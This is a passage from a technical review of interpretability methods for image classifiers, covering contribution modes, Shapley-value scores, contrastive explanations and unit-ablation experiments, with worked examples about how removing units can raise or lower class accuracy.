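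The most convincing evidence comes from switching channels off. Melander and colleagues took the two modes that most closely followed the black widow class and removed the 2% of channels with the highest weights in those modes. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. When they kept only these high-weight channels, the network could classify black widows and almost nothing else.

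Across all 1,000 classes, removing the network's ability to recognize a class took fewer channels when the channels were chosen by contribution modes than by activation modes. The method also worked for a group of classes. Removing the channels of every mode associated with dogs in layers 12 to 15 left the network unable to classify dogs but otherwise mostly intact.

These tests were not designed to find units that serve competing classes. Most used a random comparison class from ImageNet's 1,000, so when the target was a black widow, the comparison was seldom another spider. If the removed channels also supported barn spiders, the averages would barely show it. The modes also came only from positive contributions, so lowering the winning class's score could not get a channel into a mode.

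Results were weaker in ViT-B, a vision transformer, though contribution modes still outperformed activation modes. Melander and colleagues treated the units of each block's multilayer perceptron (the part that processes each image patch separately) as a layer. Removing all of a layer's units typically reduced performance by only about 10%, since information can bypass them.

One experiment removed units from the deeper half of the transformer, choosing those with the highest weights in an activation mode that followed a class. The removal hurt randomly chosen other classes more than the class itself, so some units may fire for a class while lowering its score. The result needs repeating because each of the six trials used only ten classes and ten images per class.

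### Scores for concepts at several levels

CODEC starts from the network's answer. A different approach starts from a concept, including concepts that the network never had as labels, and looks for the units that carry it. Wang, Lee and Qi, in *HINT* (2022), took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy, so that a husky is also a dog, a mammal and an animal. Their method has three steps:

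1. Use gradients to find the positions in a hidden layer that matter most to the concept, and collect the activations of all units there.
2. Train a separate linear classifier to tell these activations from those of other concepts and the background.
3. Measure how much each unit contributes to that classifier, using Shapley values.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Suppose a classifier is 50% confident with neither of two units, 50% confident with either one alone, and 90% confident with both. Whichever unit comes first adds nothing, and whichever comes second adds 40 points, so each gets the average of 20. A unit that is useful only in company therefore still gets credit. With hundreds of units there are too many possible teams, so Wang and colleagues sampled $M$ random teams $S_i$ and computed

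$$\phi = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{r}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(L^{S_i \cup d}(r) - L^{S_i}(r)\Big)\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of collected positions $r$, and $L^{S}$ is the classifier's confidence when only the units in $S$ keep their real activations. The difference is what unit $d$ adds to the team.

A unit is called multimodal here if it has high scores for several concepts, not because it combines images and text. In the last convolutional stage of VGG-19, which has 512 units, unit 445 was among the ten highest-scoring units for animal, vertebrate, mammal and carnivore. It also contributed to canine, so it looks like a sensible shared feature. Unit 199 contributed to both bird and car, and the bird classifier responded to the wheels of cars. The two classes might share a rounded shape, or the unit might be polysemantic, but the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

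The score also can't show whether unit 199 supports both concepts, because the formula takes an absolute value. A unit that lowers the classifier's confidence in "bird" scores as highly as one that raises it by the same amount.

The classifiers are also add-ons, trained separately from the network. Wang and colleagues checked the scores by using the chosen units to locate objects in pictures, and 20 units picked by Shapley value did better than 20 picked by classifier weight or at random. This is good evidence that the units carry information about the concept. Whether the network uses that information for its class scores is another matter. (Neuron Shapley, an earlier method, applies Shapley values to the network's own performance.)

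### Why this class and not its rival

An explanation of a single class score can miss a conflict even when every number in it is correct. The table uses the earlier example of the fountain that the invented network mistook for a fireboat. It splits the other units' contributions among a stone basin unit, an open water unit and everything else.

| Source | Fountain | Fireboat | Fountain minus fireboat |
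|---|---|---|---|
| Water jet unit | +1.2 | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| Stone basin unit | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Open water unit | +0.9 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | +1.1 | +1.3 | −0.2 |
| Class score | 4.2 | 4.4 | −0.2 |

The jet unit did more than anything else to make the answer wrong, but an explanation of the fountain score would rank it first, as the best evidence for the right answer. Only the basin unit helped to distinguish the fountain from a fireboat. It ranks second in the fountain column and last among the units in the fireboat column. The conflict appears only in the last column, which shows each row's contribution to the margin.

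Gu, Yang and Tresp, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), ran into a similar problem with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with a class score and passes it back through the network as "relevance". Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they added. In one common version,

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

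where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the next layer, and $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight between them if it is positive and zero otherwise. Only active units can receive relevance, and the same units are active whichever class the calculation starts from. The resulting maps of important pixels were almost identical for the three leading classes, and even for a random selection of ten others.

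The contrastive method computed a second map for the opposite of the class, subtracted it from the first, and kept only the positive values. For "zebra", the opposite was either all the other classes together or a copy of the zebra output with its weights reversed. In pictures with a zebra and an elephant, the original method highlighted both animals for both classes, while the contrastive method highlighted the correct animal for each class.

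The gain was smaller in a numerical test. Gu and colleagues covered the patch that each method rated most relevant and measured how far the output for the true class fell. On VGG16, it fell by 0.37 with the original method, 0.38 or 0.39 with the two contrastive versions, and 0.45 with Guided Backpropagation, an older method.

For eight active hidden units in VGG16, the original method gave nearly the same map of a toyshop picture, while the contrastive method linked the units to different toys, including a lion, a gorilla and a panda. Covering the patch linked to a unit usually lowered that unit's activation most. Similar classes, which networks tend to confuse, still got similar maps. Contrasting a class with all the others also doesn't single out the rival class that won.

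Later methods explain why a network favors one class over a rival. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases this as "Why P, rather than Q?", and Leino and colleagues had already used the difference between two class outputs in 2018. For a sports car, the two channels in a middle layer of VGG16 that most influenced the "sports car" output responded to a wheel and the side of the car. When they measured influence on the difference between "sports car" and "convertible", the top channel responded to the hard top. Wheels matter to both classes, so they don't help much to tell them apart.

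A further version, which Wang and Wang proposed in 2022, takes all the rivals into account but gives the strongest ones the most weight:

$$\phi^t_{\text{weighted}} = \phi^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\,\phi^s$$

Here $\phi^t$ is the ordinary explanation of class $t$, and $\alpha_s$ is the probability of class $s$ after leaving out $t$. If one other class has most of the remaining probability, this is close to an explanation of the margin, which is the score of $t$ minus the score of that class.

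Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments with a VGG-16 trained on 200 bird species. They chose pictures on which the second most likely species had a probability above 10%. They then kept only the regions that an explanation marked as positive for a class, blurred the rest, and measured the class's probability relative to the other leading class. These are the results for explanations based on activation times gradient:

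| What stayed visible | Top class | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.712 | 0.288 |
| Regions positive for the class alone | 0.695 | 0.560 |
| Regions positive in the contrastive explanation | 0.789 | 0.738 |

Keeping the image regions that raised the top class's score slightly weakened that class relative to its rival, so much of what raised its score must have raised the rival's at least as much. Each region combines the effects of many units, but the conflict is the same as in the fountain example. Eriksson and colleagues reproduced the original paper's numbers but couldn't match its heatmaps, and they found an error in one of its equations.

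*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) presents a concept-based method that can explain why a network predicts a class, or why it predicts one class over another.

One test on ResNet-50 used the explanation for a class to select six image crops, none of which the network assigned to that class, and combined them into one picture. In the February 2025 version of the paper, the network assigned the combined picture to the class for 710 of the 1,000 classes. A random collage would hardly ever be assigned to the class, so the explanations must contain features that lead the network to choose it.

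However, the test addresses why the network predicts class A, not why it scores A higher than B. A feature that A and B share could help a collage succeed without explaining how the network separates the two classes. A successful collage also doesn't show which units contributed to the prediction.

CODEC could in principle fill this gap. In their supplement, Melander and colleagues computed contributions to the top score minus the second-highest score, and these were about as sparse as contributions to the top score alone. The modes captured more than 85% of the variation in these contributions in each of the four layers they analysed. Melander and colleagues don't report any ablations based on these contributions, which would be the obvious next experiment for studying confusion.

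### When the methods disagree

In a network without nonlinear steps, activation times gradient and Integrated Gradients give the same result for the same baseline. In a real network they can differ, and Integrated Gradients also depends on the choice of baseline. In the example of the score that stops rising at activation 1, the unit's contribution would fall from 1 to 0 if the baseline were an image on which its activation was already 1. Both results are valid because they measure the contribution relative to different baselines, and there is no agreed standard for which baseline to use.

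The same applies to blurring parts of a picture. When Eriksson and colleagues replaced the hidden regions with zeros, the 0.695 in the table fell to 0.663, and with average colours it fell to 0.676. The pattern held in this case, but confirming that required testing these other replacements.

Redundant units cause a worse problem, because no single number per unit can describe what happens when one or both are switched off. Suppose a class score equals the sum of two activations but can't exceed 1, and both activations are 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives each unit a contribution of 0.5. Switching off either unit alone doesn't change the score, because the other keeps it at 1, but switching off both lowers it by 1.

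Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, compared attributions with the effects of actually switching filters off. For each test image, they switched off a random 5% of the 22,720 filters in a ResNet-50, recorded the margin between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and repeated this 100,000 times. They then used linear regression to score each filter's effect on the margin.

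On new random ablations, these scores predicted the margin better than conductance, a related measure of internal influence, and a gradient-based estimate. Part of this advantage came from fitting the regression to ablations of the same kind, but its scores still predicted the margin better when a different share of filters was switched off. They also did better than scores from switching off one filter at a time, which suggests that backup effects like the one above are common enough to matter.

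Ablation also has a weakness. As Shah and colleagues point out, setting a filter to zero doesn't remove it from the network. Later layers still receive its output, in a combination with other activations that may never have occurred in training, and that unfamiliar combination can cause part of the change in the margin.

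## What happens when units are removed

In an ablation experiment, researchers switch off a unit, run the test images through the network and record which answers change. They can do this in any layer without estimating the unit's contribution, because removing the unit also removes all its effects on later layers. But the same removal can look harmless or severe depending on whether researchers count mistakes over all classes together or class by class. A 2018 dispute about whether selective units matter arose from this difference.

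### Overall accuracy and class accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether units with high class selectivity matter more to a network than other units. They removed units one at a time from three networks: a small one trained on MNIST handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. After each removal, they measured the loss on the test images, which rises as the network gives the correct labels less probability.

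Selectivity turned out to be a poor guide. The rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 on MNIST and −0.428 on CIFAR-10, so in the CIFAR-10 network the more selective units mattered less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and they warned that studying networks through such units could mislead. (Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for general readers, call units with puzzling responses "confusing neurons". They mean units that confuse people, not units that make a network confuse classes.)

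Zhou and colleagues ran similar removals on AlexNet and ResNet-18 but measured accuracy separately for each class. Their results for overall accuracy agreed with the earlier ones. In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing any single unit in the three convolutional layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The unit that responds to beds shows how much this average can hide. Without it, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A drop of 0.2 points averaged over 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, so these two classes account for roughly half of the net loss. (Rounding makes this figure approximate.)

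The waterfall class dropped 50 points when the waterfall unit was removed. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, one unit responds to trade signs on a white background, and removing it hurt performance on the ambulance, tow truck and pop bottle classes. Lettering is arguably part of an ambulance, but on a tow truck it seems closer to a spurious feature.

Such losses were common. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet-Places, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to lower accuracy more on the worst-hit class but less overall. The two sets of results are compatible because a selective unit mainly affects a few classes, which have little effect on an average over 365.

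### Twenty units and ten digits

In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) used a network small enough to examine every unit. It has 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and it labels 94.6% of the 10,000 MNIST test digits correctly. They removed each of the 20 first-layer units in turn, and the table gives the changes in percentage points for five of them.

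| Unit removed | Overall accuracy | Digits most affected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9, each down by more than 80 |
| 3 | −25.4 | 5, up by 5.7, while other digits fell |
| 20 | −14.6 | 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | −11.6 | mainly 1 |
| 6 | −1.4 | little effect |

When unit 12 was removed, the digits 6 and 8 also lost about 30 points each, so most of the digits depended on it. Unit 19 is close to a detector for one class. Three other units had as little effect as unit 6. The overall losses are far larger than in AlexNet, probably because one unit is 5% of this layer. They are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a network with hundreds of units per layer.

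The gain on digit 5 was the largest from removing any of the 20 units, but smaller gains appeared across the other removals. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training traded errors on a few digits for correct answers on many more. Zhou and colleagues also saw slight gains in some classes, but they judged these not meaningful and didn't show them in detail, because the classes had no obvious connection to what the unit detected.

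### Does a gain prove that the unit confused the class?

A gain in a class's accuracy after a unit is removed does not by itself show that the unit had been causing confusion between that class and others. Class accuracy ignores false positives, which are images of other classes that receive the label, so a network that labeled every image "5" would score 100% on fives.

Here is an invented case with 100 fountains and 100 fireboats:

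| Correct class | Labelled fountain, unit on | Labelled fireboat, unit on | Labelled fountain, unit off | Labelled fireboat, unit off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fountain | 70 | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| Fireboat | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Fountain accuracy rises from 70% to 80% when the unit is off. But the network now labels 120 pictures as fountains instead of 90, and only 67% of those labels are correct, down from 78%. Accuracy over both classes falls from 75% to 70%, so the network is worse at telling fountains from fireboats.

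In one narrow sense, the unit did confuse some of those fountains. If the network classifies an image correctly only when a unit is off, the unit was lowering the correct class's score relative to the label that had won, assuming that the change comes from losing the unit and not from the unfamiliar state of the damaged network. But the unit may have been pushing from fountain towards fireboat in pictures of both, as the water jet unit does, and here the push was right more often than wrong. So a class gain is evidence that the unit confused individual images. It doesn't show that the unit responds wrongly to the class, or that the network would be better without it.

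This could easily explain the result for digit 5. The MNIST test set has 892 fives, so a gain of 5.7 points is about 51 images. Over the whole test set, the damaged network got about 2,540 fewer images right, so it made about 2,590 more mistakes on the other nine digits. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the network would have labelled nearly 290 more images of other digits as "5". Meyes and colleagues show which images the network newly got wrong but not which labels it gave them.

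*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) makes the same inference about an audio network that classifies music by genre. Removing 26 units shared by the classes "classical" and "jazz" raised accuracy on "country" and "pop". The paper suggests that the network had relied too much on the shared units and now made fewer mistakes. That may be right, but weakening two genres would also make the network predict the others more often, which could by itself raise their accuracy.

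Removing a unit can also raise a class's accuracy by chance. The tests by Zhou and colleagues had 50 images per class on ImageNet, where one image changes a class's accuracy by 2 percentage points, and 200 on Places, where it changes it by 0.5. Suppose that removing a unit changes three of a class's 50 answers between right and wrong, and that each change is equally likely to go either way. The class then has a one in eight chance of gaining 6 points. If this happened in each of 1,000 classes, about 125 would gain 6 points even if the unit had no tendency to confuse them. Anyone who picks the largest gain from hundreds of classes, and then the most striking unit from a layer, will almost certainly find an apparent effect.

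A paired test deals with part of this by comparing the two answers to each image. If $b$ is the number of images of a class that the removal corrects and $c$ is the number that it spoils, then

$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

shows how surprising the change is. When the removal has no real tendency either way, $z$ mostly stays between −2 and 2. This is the idea behind McNemar's test.

For digit 5, the published numbers give a lower limit on $z$. The intact network got at least 91.4% of every digit right, so it missed at most 77 fives. The removal can't have corrected more than those 77, and since the net gain was about 51, it introduced at most 26 new errors on fives. So $z$ is at least 5, which is very unlikely to be luck even for the best of 200 combinations of unit and digit. The gain on fives is probably real, but the number of false positives that came with it is unknown.

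This objection also doesn't apply to the large losses that Zhou and colleagues report. The waterfall class lost a net 100 of its 200 images, so $z$ is −7 or below. Two of their other experiments support the general pattern of losses.

In one experiment, the researchers mixed a layer's units into random directions and removed one direction at a time. The worst-hit class usually lost less accuracy than when they removed a real unit. In the other experiment, they trained five copies of AlexNet-Places from different random starts. They then used units from three copies to train a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's activations, which class its removal would hurt most. The classifier was right for 38–39% of units from the other two copies, which would hardly be possible with 365 classes if the losses were noise. The researchers did not examine accuracy gains in either experiment.

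Settling the question for gains would take four things, all of them fairly cheap:

- A full confusion matrix before and after the removal, which counts how many images of each class received each label. This would reveal the false positives.
- A paired test, corrected for the number of units and classes tried.
- Two sets of images, one for choosing the unit and class and another for measuring the gain.
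- A comparison with an intact network whose score for the class has simply been raised until it gives that label as often as the damaged one. If class accuracy rises just as much, the gain says nothing special about the unit.

### Pairs of units

Removing one unit can understate its role if another unit can compensate for the loss. Meyes and colleagues therefore removed units from the first hidden layer in pairs. When they removed units 12 and 19 together, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes that it had still classified correctly after losing either unit alone. Units 4 and 16 were the pair whose joint removal had the largest effect beyond the sum of their separate effects.

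Removing two units together could also raise accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains. Removing unit 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 points and removing unit 10 raised it by 0.45, but removing both raised it by 5.16. The extra 1.57 points correspond to about 14 images.

Meyes and colleagues take the larger losses as evidence of redundancy, meaning that the two units represented the same features. A simpler explanation may be that accuracy records only whether the correct class wins, not by how much. Suppose an image of a six is classified correctly by a margin of 1.0, and two units each contribute 0.6 of that margin. Removing one unit leaves the six ahead by 0.4, but removing both puts it behind by 0.2. The number of correct answers changes only when both are removed, even though their contributions to the margin add up exactly and the units may detect different things.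 The same arithmetic applies to gains. If a five trails by 1.0 and two units each contribute 0.6 to that deficit, the five wins only when both are removed.

An experiment has to record margins, not just accuracy, to separate redundancy from this threshold effect. If removing both units lowers the margin by more than removing each one separately does in total, the units were redundant.

Training can be designed to create redundancy. Dropout switches off a random share of units at each training step, so the network learns not to depend on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to half of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing a single unit from that layer reduced accuracy far less for the worst-affected classes. The network's overall accuracy was 2% lower, fewer units in the layer matched a recognisable concept, and individual units in the preceding layer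 became more important to particular classes. Batch normalization also made individual classes less sensitive to the removal of a single unit, but left overall accuracy about the same.

This robustness may have a limit. Morcos and colleagues argue that dropout encourages a network to make only as many copies of its information as it needs to cope with dropout during training. Their MNIST networks withstood the removal of units up to the fraction that dropout had switched off in training. Beyond that fraction, networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated much faster than networks trained on true labels.

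Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from one of the two most important layers of VGG-19, a larger convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and then retrained the network. After one pass through the training images, its top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the correct class among the five highest scores) was within one percentage point of the original. Even after repeated rounds had removed about 80% of the filters in such a layer, retraining brought accuracy back to within 4 points. The remaining filters can therefore take over the work of those removed, but they may have learned to do so during the retraining.

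### The units that matter most to one class

Zhou and colleagues also removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Class accuracy fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of units at random made almost no difference. These figures may be somewhat too high, because Zhou and colleagues don't mention using separate images to choose the units and to measure the drop in accuracy.

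Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by ranking units on training images and testing their removal on other images. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. The four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in other scenes.

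The score for a class is the network's accuracy at telling it from all the others in a balanced two-way task, where guessing gives 50%. For ski resorts, the score was 81.4% before any units were removed.

| Units removed | Ski resort, two-way accuracy | All classes, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important to ski resort | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
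| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern held for the other scenes. On average over all 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its two-way accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Classes depend on different but overlapping sets of units. The 365 lists of 20 have 7,300 places in total and there are only 512 units, so a unit appears on about 14 lists on average. Removing the 20 ski resort units barely reduced overall accuracy, presumably because the remaining units provided enough evidence for most of the other classes that used some of those 20.

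Bau and colleagues also counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important. Units important to many classes matched a visible concept better, as measured by IoU, than units important to one class or none. This suggests that much of the sharing in this layer comes from shared features such as snow and trees, not from polysemantic units. The evidence isn't conclusive, because units that detect something common could both matter to many classes and reach a high IoU more easily. A unit's mask always covers about 1% of all positions, which limits its IoU with a very rare concept that covers less.

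Removing the least important units could raise ski resort accuracy. This gain has better support than the earlier ones because it appeared on separate images and the two-way score counts false positives, though it gives each one little weight. If the score averages the accuracy on ski resorts and the accuracy on other scenes, as "balanced" normally means, recognising one more of the 100 ski resorts offsets wrongly labelling 364 of the 36,400 other scenes. The score can therefore rise just because the network answers "ski resort" more often.

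### Averaging over many damaged networks

The effect of removing a unit depends on which other units are present. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, handle this by applying Shapley values to the performance of the whole network. A unit's value is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}}$$

where $N$ is the set of all units, $S$ is a team without unit $i$, and $V$ is the performance of a network in which only the units in the team still work. Researchers can choose any measure of performance for $V$, such as overall accuracy or accuracy on one class.

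If two units can each fully compensate for the other's removal, each gets half the credit, whereas removing them one at a time would give both an importance of zero.

Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values in three steps:

1. Put all the units in a random order and remove them one by one, recording how much performance changes each time.
2. Stop when the network has become useless, and count the remaining changes as zero.
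3. Repeat with new orders and average the results, but keep sampling only those units that might still belong among the 100 most important.

Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, has 17,216 filters. Removing the ten filters rated most valuable lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing 30 lowered it to chance level. Removing 20 random filters had no effect on accuracy. The 100 most valuable filters were more common in early layers, where a filter's output feeds into almost everything that follows. This helps explain why removing so few filters can disable the whole network.

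To study single classes, Ghorbani and Zou used class accuracy as $V$ and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For the four classes shown (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 remaining filters ruined accuracy on the class but left the network's overall performance intact. These filters were mostly in deeper layers. One dumbbell filter responded to people with visible arms, a spurious feature that often appears with dumbbells in photographs.

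Shapley values were better for identifying these filters than conductance or removing one filter at a time. Removing the top 20 filters for carousel lowered accuracy on that class to 8% when the filters were ranked by Shapley value and to 40% when they were ranked by conductance.

Using class accuracy as $V$ brings back the problem of false positives. A filter that makes the network predict "zebra" more often gets a positive value for zebra even if most of the extra predictions are for images of horses. The average also differs from the effect of a single removal because it measures the unit's usefulness across many damaged networks. A unit that helps the network classify one image but causes an error on another gets one number for both effects.

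Units with negative values are natural candidates for confusing units. Ghorbani and Zou looked for them in SqueezeNet, a small network they had trained to label faces as male or female, which made many mistakes on the faces of Black women. They measured performance on a dataset with equal numbers of faces from four groups. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9% and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%.

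A shift towards answering "female" can't explain all of this improvement, because every man mislabelled as a woman would have lowered the average. This is one of the better examples of a gain from removing units. Ghorbani and Zou don't mention testing on faces they hadn't used to choose the filters, so part of the improvement may still come from choosing filters that suited those particular faces.

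Ghorbani and Zou replaced a filter's output with its average, while most of the other experiments here replaced it with zero. Morcos and colleagues had compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 and found that using the average did more damage.

The choice of replacement value can even change a unit's apparent role. The water jet unit has readout weights of 0.6 for fountain and 0.9 for fireboat. It doesn't fire on a fountain without a jet, so setting it to zero there changes nothing. But if its average activation is 0.3, setting it to that average lowers the fountain's margin over fireboat by 0.09, which makes it look as if the unit had been supporting the fountain.

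### Are selective units expendable?

Two later studies returned to the doubts about selective units. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues removed single units from the two 4,096-unit layers before the class scores in AlexNet and VGG-19. In the earlier layer, removing less selective units tended to do more damage, with a correlation between selectivity and damage of −0.43 in AlexNet and −0.32 in VGG-19. In the later layer, the correlation was only about −0.1 in both networks.

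Removing some selective units slightly improved the network's overall loss. Kanda and colleagues examined 597 such units in AlexNet and found that removing one typically made the network worse on that unit's preferred class and better on the others. This looks like direct evidence that one unit supports its own class and confuses the rest.

However, the average improvement in the other classes follows from how they chose the units. They selected units whose removal lowered the total loss on these same images. The preferred class makes up only a thousandth of that total, and its loss rose, so the loss on the other classes must have fallen on average. The harm to the preferred class is more informative because the selection didn't guarantee it.

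The changes were also tiny, and Kanda and colleagues tested only the five images of each class that the network recognised best. A lower loss on such images may just mean that the network became more confident in answers that were already right. When the researchers kept 1,000 units in a layer and varied the share of selective ones, a mixture of selective and less selective units gave the best accuracy, and they didn't conclude that selective units are useless.

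Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, suspected that selectivity predicts damage poorly because it leaves out how strongly a unit fires. For each class, they sorted the units of a layer into 16 equal groups by how much more each unit responded to the class than to others and by how active it was in general. They then removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

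Removing the group of units that were both most selective and most active did the most damage in all four networks tested (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). The size of the effect varied widely by class and layer. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing this group pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, while "junco", a small bird, fell by no more than 60 in any layer. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, removing other groups also had an effect. A study that uses selectivity alone would average this group with other selective units whose removal does little, which could explain the weak correlations from 2018.

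Hayne and colleagues found that units that respond less to a class than to other classes also carry information about it. A simple classifier could recognise the class from their activations, but removing them did not affect the network's ability to identify it. The researchers conclude that the network doesn't rely on these units to identify the class.

That conclusion may go too far. Removing a unit that hardly fires on pictures of juncos can't change much on those pictures. But the unit may fire on other birds and lower the junco score for them, which would prevent false positives. Hayne and colleagues measured the effect of removal only on images of the class itself, so their test couldn't detect this.

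*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (2024) treats selective units as more important. It reports an experiment that silenced groups of face-selective units in a network. Categories that activated those units more strongly lost more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.61. The correlation was similar, at −0.54, with only the most selective 1% of units in each layer. Silencing the face-selective units in the first five layers also weakened the response to faces in the sixth, so the units in different layers seem to form a chain.

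### Newer networks

Most of these results come from convolutional networks that were already old in 2020, and the experiments from 2018 and 2020 remain the usual points of reference. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, still compare their work with those experiments, although they remove single weights instead of whole units. At most about 25% of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% that mattered most to accuracy, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This is another reason not to infer a weight's importance from its size.

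There is less evidence for vision transformers. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) removes circuits, which are connected groups of units that represent a concept. This lowered accuracy in transformers by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points when the same number of random units were removed. *ReMem* (2025) switches off single units in a transformer's multilayer perceptrons to find the images whose output depends on each unit. In the last blocks, the most critical units were closely tied to particular class labels. Both findings are consistent with those from convolutional networks, where a small set of units matters a great deal to certain classes.

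How a transformer was trained may matter as much as its design. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* compares two models with almost identical structures, one trained with labels from the start and one that first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. According to a gradient-based measure, the most influential single units were in nearly opposite layers of the two models. The results of removing units from one model might therefore be misleading about the other.

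Zhou and colleagues measured how removing one unit from AlexNet changes accuracy for every class, but none of these transformer studies reports this.

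## From misclassified images back to the units responsible

Someone debugging a network starts with a set of mistakes, such as fountains labelled as fireboats, and has to find which of hundreds or thousands of units contributed to them. This reverses the order of a removal experiment, which starts with a unit and checks which classifications change without it. NeuroInspect, which Ju and colleagues published in 2023, is the main method for tracing mistakes back to individual units. It ranks the units in the last hidden layer, visualizes what they respond to in different classes, and then adjusts the readout weights of the units a person selects.

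### The smallest change that fixes a mistake

For each misclassified image, Ju and colleagues look for a small change to the activations that restores the correct label. The change is a list of numbers $\omega$, one per unit, which all start at zero. They minimise

$$L = \text{CE}\big(a(x) + \omega,\ y\big) + 0.1\,|\omega|_1 + 0.01\,|\omega|_2$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of activations and $y$ is the correct class. The first term, the cross-entropy, is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. The term $|\omega|_1$ adds up the sizes of all the changes, which tends to leave most units exactly as they were. The term $|\omega|_2$ is the overall length of the list and discourages very large changes to a single unit.

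A positive value in $\omega$ means the unit should have fired more, and Ju and colleagues call its feature insufficient. A negative value means the unit should have fired less, and they call its feature excessive. They take the five top-ranked units for each image and count how often each unit appears across all the mistakes of a class. A person then inspects the units that appear for at least 3% of them.

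This ranking doesn't single out confusing units. In the invented example, fountain lost to fireboat by 0.2, and the jet unit had an activation of 2 and weights of 0.6 for fountain and 0.9 for fireboat. Suppose the stone basin unit had an activation of 1, so that its weights equal its contributions, 1.0 for fountain and 0.1 for fireboat. Lowering the jet unit's activation by slightly more than 0.67 would fix the mistake, and so would raising the basin unit's by slightly more than 0.22. If only these two units could change, minimizing the loss above would raise the basin unit's activation and leave the jet unit's unchanged.

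NeuroInspect would therefore report an insufficient basin, even though the jet unit did the most to cause the mistake and the basin unit did the most to prevent it. This is because the change required in a single unit is the deficit divided by the difference between the unit's weights to the two classes, regardless of how strongly the unit fired on the image.

The loss also sets no lower limit on the new activations, although a ResNet can't produce negative ones in this layer. Minimizing the loss could therefore fix a mistake by changing a unit's activation from zero to a negative value, and the unit would then be classed as excessive even though it was inactive.

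Ju and colleagues look for false correlations among the insufficient features. If every dog in the training set sat near a chair, for example, the network may fail to recognize a dog with no chair in sight, and the ranking may then show that a chair unit fired too little. On that picture, the chair unit is a supporting unit that the network had come to depend on, not a confusing unit, because an inactive unit contributes nothing to the margin.

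### One unit drawn in several classes

Knowing that unit 974 is excessive doesn't help much until someone can see what it detects. The usual approach is to start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the unit fires strongly. If the unit detects several features, the resulting picture tends to mix them all together.

CLIP-Illusion, the drawing method in NeuroInspect, makes a separate picture of the unit for each class. It adjusts the pixels to maximise

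$$(C + \varepsilon)\,(a_k + \gamma\, s_c)$$

where $a_k$ is the unit's activation, $s_c$ is the score of the chosen class, and $C$ is the similarity that CLIP finds between the picture and the class name. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the class counts, and $\varepsilon$ limits the damage when CLIP doesn't know the subject well. Finally, a mask hides the parts of the picture that don't activate the unit.

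Unit 0 in the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, the polysemantic unit with both bridges and dogs among its classes, shows why this helps. Ju and colleagues drew it for the 25 classes with the highest readout weights from it and presented 12 of the results:

| Feature | Classes |
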